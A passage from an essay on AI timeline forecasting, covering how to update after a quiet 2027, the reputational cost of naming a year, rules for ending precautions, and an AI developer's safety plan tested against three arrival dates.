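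The rise applies to a fixed set of calendar years. If the original 30% is spread evenly over 2028–2030, the chance of arrival within the next twelve months falls from 20% in December 2026 to 12.5% a year later. Both the rise and this fall are correct, so campaigners and sceptics could each quote the change that supports their case.

The forecast can also become less certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its range of dates. The team replied that it should on average, but that a slow year could widen the range by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

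So far the planner has not counted any other evidence. Suppose fast warning signs at the end of 2027 would appear in 60% of the cases where AI arrives in 2028–2030, but in only 30% of those where it arrives later or never.

| What the planner knows in January 2028 | 2028–2030 | After 2030, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Top-expert AI hasn't arrived | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| It hasn't arrived, but the signs are fast | 55% | 45% |
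| It hasn't arrived, and the signs are slow | 26% | 74% |

In this example, the signs matter more than the quiet year itself. With slow signs, the chance for 2028–2030 ends up below its initial 30%.

The planner should also reconsider how much to trust each forecaster. The 20% estimate gave the AI Futures Project one third of the weight. The project put the chance of advanced AI arriving in 2027 at 50%, while the other forecasters put it at 5%. If 2027 passed without advanced AI, the project's weight would fall to 21%. If the project had been 95% sure of 2027, its weight would fall to under 3%.

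### Which kind of quiet?

A quiet year may be only weak evidence against the forecast. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a long pause in 2027 would leave them untested. Because a slowdown could also become an easy excuse for a missed date, planners should write down now how long one would have to last to count as an explanation. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 added up to less than four weeks, which can't explain a miss of a year.

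The most important models might also be running inside a company, where the public can't see them. And a year could pass without top-expert AI even though AI had already overtaken human AI researchers. A developer or security agency would be making a mistake if it treated that year as uneventful.

Kokotajlo and Erdil ended their November debate with predictions for 2027, which Patel summarises. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can do both in 2027 but is not superintelligent, that supports Erdil's view. If it also can't fold laundry at that speed, both men were too optimistic about 2027, and a planner should move some probability to later dates.

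OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports estimates that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. He calculates that this makes AI's help equivalent to people working about 1.3 times as fast, whereas a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. The question is worth repeating in December 2027, because a rise in the headcount figure from 40% towards 100% would be a sign that the Automated Coder was close.

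His other check is the gap between companies. If AI's help with research already determined which company led, the one with the best in-house models should be widening its lead. Instead, Google's public models caught up during 2026. If the gap is still small at the end of 2027, that would be some evidence against a runaway feedback loop, though Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

### The damage a named year can do

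In his essay for Forethought, Ord observes that most people hear a named year as the date from which they may complain that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they hear it as a median. He worries that if nothing has happened by that year, the public will dismiss everyone associated with the warning, including people who never named the year.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project added a note to *AI 2027* to clarify that the year was not a firm prediction. Newspapers still treated the team's next forecast as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

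Four newspapers compared an old most likely year with a new median and also attributed the forecast to the wrong person. According to the AI Futures Project's January clarification, its website opened with a forecast based on Lifland's estimates, which the newspapers presented as Kokotajlo's. The page said whose estimates they were, but the team still changed the default forecast to Kokotajlo's. That was wise, because a reporter on a deadline is likely to copy the first number on the page.

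Some sympathetic readers were put off too. One, whose worldview had changed because of *AI 2027*, told the AI Futures Project that they trusted it somewhat less after its forecast moved from 2027 to 2031. The reader asked for smaller predictions that would come true or fail sooner, each with a named forecaster.

Then the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By late November the press was naming 2027 again, as in the headline of Croxton's article.

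Lifland and colleagues have come to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a missed forecast would be harder to explain away now than in 2025. If development continues at full speed and no such system appears by the end of 2027, readers should give the group's next forecast less weight.

Softening every forecast to avoid ridicule would also be a mistake. Many readers accused Todd of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His figures for the end of 2026 turned out to underestimate the pace of progress.

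A minister can avoid most of the trouble by putting the warning and the chance of non-arrival in the same sentence: "There is a one in five chance of this by the end of next year, so it probably won't happen by then, but we are preparing because the damage could be severe." The minister has to say this before the date passes, because in January 2028 it will sound like an excuse.

### Should people relax in 2028?

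*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, people who worry about AI catastrophe should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The post calls this a collective "stop loss order", after the instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a set level.

Its author accepts that AI poses a real problem but suspects that something else feeds the fear, perhaps old emotional pain that people project onto the world. The author compares talk of AI risk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Fear helps people in a burning house, the author argues, but not in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay frightened that long without exhaustion. The author blames constant alarm for burnout, deceit and contempt for outsiders, and wants people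 to describe a future they would like as well as one they dread.

The author also anticipates that if *AI 2027* fails to come true, its defenders could say that the warning changed events, and carry on as before. The author asks them to say in advance what would distinguish a warning that changed events from a forecast that was wrong.

Oliver Habryka replied that 2028 was a badly chosen date. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AI was most likely to arrive in 2032–2037, so a normal-looking 2028 would not contradict them. He would watch for when companies can no longer scale up AI just by spending more money. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, another commenter expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then, and algorithmic progress to slow too, because it depends on computing power for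 experiments. The commenter therefore thought 2032 or 2034 a more natural date for a review, but expected large changes of mind before then. A third pointed out that evidence could come sooner, for example if nobody was willing to start building five-gigawatt training systems in 2027–2028.

Other replies were about how hard to work. One commenter thought the plan to work as hard as possible now and relax in 2028 was backwards, and that most people should take it easier today and work harder as the danger gets closer, while a few always work at full effort in case it is closer than it looks. Another saw no reason to wait until 2028 to be less miserable, since people can work on a serious problem without living in dread. By the end of the exchange, the post's author no longer seemed to favour the 2028 policy.

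Habryka's objection was right in 2025 but is weaker now. For someone who shares the AI Futures Project's present forecast, reaching 2028 without even a superhuman AI researcher would be a considerable surprise. That makes 2028 a good year to review the plan, but stopping automatically would be a mistake because the planning distribution would still give a 37.5% chance of arrival within three years. The proposal also lacks an equivalent of the preset price in a stop-loss order, which is the order's most important part. Its condition, "basically like it does today", is so vague that people could decide afterwards whether it had been met.

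The psychological theory is hard to test, according to the post itself, and frightened people can still be right about a danger. But if the alarm merely loops, like a Shepard tone, the expected date should recede about as fast as time passes. Readers can check this against the history of Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI, published by the AI Futures Project. The team reconstructed the earliest two dates.

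| Forecast made | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | About 52 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | About 30 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About 10 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 |

The forecast date came much closer over the whole period, but it was no closer in January 2026 than in December 2022. Someone who began listening in 2022 therefore had some reason to feel that they were hearing the same thing over and over. One person's forecasts can't settle the matter, but anyone can keep a table like this for the forecasters they rely on.

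### Rules for standing down

Most emergency plans include detailed instructions for starting measures but little about how to stop them. Without rules for stopping, an organisation may keep an expensive measure out of habit or drop a useful one because everyone is tired of it.

Planners should review the plan on fixed dates and after any trigger. For a 2027 plan, sensible dates are the end of June 2027 and January 2028, then every January. Between reviews, planners can ignore most of the news. Ord lists spending less time on daily AI news as one consequence of taking the possibility of late arrival seriously, and planners who have already chosen their warning signs will miss little by doing so.

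An *expiry clause* ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. It forces a decision but doesn't guarantee a good one. When 16 surveillance powers in America's 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. Reviewers need evidence about whether the measure worked, so the law or policy should specify who collects it.

Frequent expiry dates are also risky for measures that people still need. Suppose each renewal vote has a 5% chance of failing for unrelated political reasons. A law that must be renewed every six months needs seven renewals to cover four years, which gives it a 30% chance of lapsing by accident, compared with 5% for a law that lasts two years and needs only one renewal. Short terms suit powers that a government could abuse, but protection against theft shouldn't expire at all.

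A funder can fund work in stages, for example by approving a three-year programme but releasing one year's budget at a time, with enough notice for staff to find other work if the next stage isn't funded. Each stage should produce something useful on its own, because a project like a secure data centre protects nothing if it is left half-built.

A precaution should start and end at different thresholds, so that small fluctuations don't repeatedly switch it on and off. A developer might begin extra testing when its measure of capability doubles in less than three months, and end it only after two quarterly checks in a row show a doubling time above four months. This works for precautions tied to the speed of progress. But a dangerous ability doesn't go away when progress slows, so a precaution tied to an ability should end only when a lasting safeguard replaces it or better tests show that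 the first result was wrong.

| Measure | When it ends | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours for the safety team | After 90 days, followed by leave | It ends |
| Government power to halt training in an emergency | After a year, unless parliament renews it | It ends |
| Multi-year building programme | At a yearly review | The current stage finishes, and the next doesn't start |
| Hold on new in-house uses of a model | When safeguards pass an outside test, or the evaluator rules out the danger | It continues |
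| Protection of a model's weights | When the company deletes them | It continues |

The last column matters because committees often fail to decide. A measure should continue by default if ending it wrongly could do permanent harm.

For each commitment, planners also need to write down the probability they used, their reasons, the cost, the option they rejected and what would change their minds. Otherwise they will judge the decision by how things turned out. Someone who prepares for an event with a 20% chance of happening should expect the preparation to prove unnecessary four times out of five, and that alone doesn't make preparing a mistake.

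A written scenario can serve as such a record. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Kokotajlo compares *AI 2027* with actual events. When Lifland and Kokotajlo made the same comparison in February 2026, they calculated that, at the pace so far, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A planner who had kept that calculation would not be surprised if spring 2027 passed uneventfully.

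### The same rules for one person

The planning distribution gives an 80% chance that 2027 ends without top-expert AI and a 50% chance that 2030 does too. Those odds weaken a claim that *Consider chilling out in 2028* quotes from people who worry about AI, that there is no point in saving for retirement. Nobody knows whether people would still need savings after such AI arrives. How much to save depends far more on income, family and health than on any AI forecast, but a person can at least avoid steps that are expensive to reverse, such as emptying a pension early.

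Sleep, exercise and a postponed medical appointment are worth attention whichever year advanced AI arrives. Ord says that people working on AI are in a race but don't know whether it is a sprint or a marathon. Someone who chooses to sprint can set an end date in advance, for example by working long hours for six months and booking a holiday for when they are over.

For education and careers, it often helps to check whether a choice can be made in stages. A student with a place on a course can ask to defer it for a year instead of turning it down. An employee who wants to try AI policy may be able to take unpaid leave or a six-month secondment before resigning. Each should write down why they made the change and when they will review it. If the reason was "AI will probably arrive before I graduate", January 2028 is a good time to check whether they still believe it.

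People also lose time by reacting to every new forecast. Someone who drops a project that would pay off in 2029 and spends four months looking for a faster one may end up with a worse project that finishes no sooner.

### One plan on three paths

A planner can test these rules before relying on them by running one plan through several futures. Suppose an AI developer adopts the following plan in December 2026, with illustrative costs:

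- **Basic protection**, 10 units at once: fewer people with access to model weights, a stop mechanism that works, drills and a contract with an outside evaluator.
- **Security against the most capable states**, 30 units in three yearly stages, starting in January 2027. When the slow work is finished, the company can switch to this level within six months.
- **Training new safety researchers**, 2 units a year.
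- **An emergency step**, 5 units for each 90 days: a hold on new in-house uses of the strongest model, with staff moved to testing it. It starts when the evaluator can't rule out that the model could replace most of the company's programmers.

The developer can't see which path it is on, so its decisions have to be the same on every path until the evidence differs. In this test, the trigger goes off in April 2027 on all three paths. The test shouldn't let the developer ignore the trigger on the paths where it turns out to be a false alarm, because the developer couldn't know that yet.

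**Arrival in late 2027.** In July, the evaluator finds that the model has become stronger, and the company renews the emergency step then and again in the autumn. It also stops the building work and spends the remaining half of that year's security money on isolating the model. By the end of December it has spent 37 units: 10 on basic protection, 10 on security, 2 on training and 15 on the emergency. It regrets the 5 units spent on an unfinished building and the 2 spent on researchers who are still in training. It regrets much more that it didn't start on state-level security in 2024 or 2025, because a foreign government may now be able to steal the model.

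**Arrival in mid-2031.** In July 2027, the evaluator uses better tests to rule out the danger, so the emergency step ends after its first 90 days. The company has spent 27 units by December and regrets the 5 that went on a false alarm. In January 2028, nothing has arrived and some directors want to cancel the second stage of security. They check their written record, which shows that they had judged a quiet 2027 four times as likely as an arrival, and they release the money. The company finishes the slow work at the end of 2029, having spent 51 units. A real trigger follows in June 2030, and the new security is working by December, about six months before top-expert AI arrives. If the directors had put off the second stage for a year, it would have been ready only as the model arrived. They also revise the test that caused the false alarm, and by 2031 the first trained researchers are running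 the evaluations.

**Arrival after 2040.** Events are the same until January 2029, by which time the warning signs have slowed. The company finishes the work it has begun but holds back the third stage, so it has spent 41 units by the end of that year. It regrets the false alarm and some of the 20 units spent on security, because much of the equipment will be obsolete before a state-level thief wants anything it protects. The training programme continues at 2 units a year and is the plan's best investment, because its first students have more than a decade of experience when they are needed. Almost everything else in the plan changes. The company rewrites its thresholds for new kinds of AI, replaces the evaluator's contract several times and restarts the third stage when the signs speed up in the late 2030s.

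| | Late 2027 | Mid-2031 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent by the end of 2027 | 37 | 27 | 27 |
| Spent by the end of 2029 | – | 51 | 41 |
| Emergency step | April 2027, renewed twice | False alarm in 2027, real one in 2030 | False alarm in 2027, real one near arrival |
| Main regret | State-level security started too late | The false alarm | Equipment bought too early |
| Main revision | Security money moves to isolation | Better tests | Third stage postponed, thresholds rewritten |

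The developer could recover from its regrets on the two later paths, but it might not recover from the one on the first path because it can't make up the missing years. Before adopting the plan, it should therefore add a rule that if the evaluator can't rule out the danger before state-level security is ready, the developer will keep the model on a single isolated site and won't train a stronger one until it can protect it. Following that rule could be very expensive in 2027, so the directors should find out in December 2026 whether they are willing to do it.
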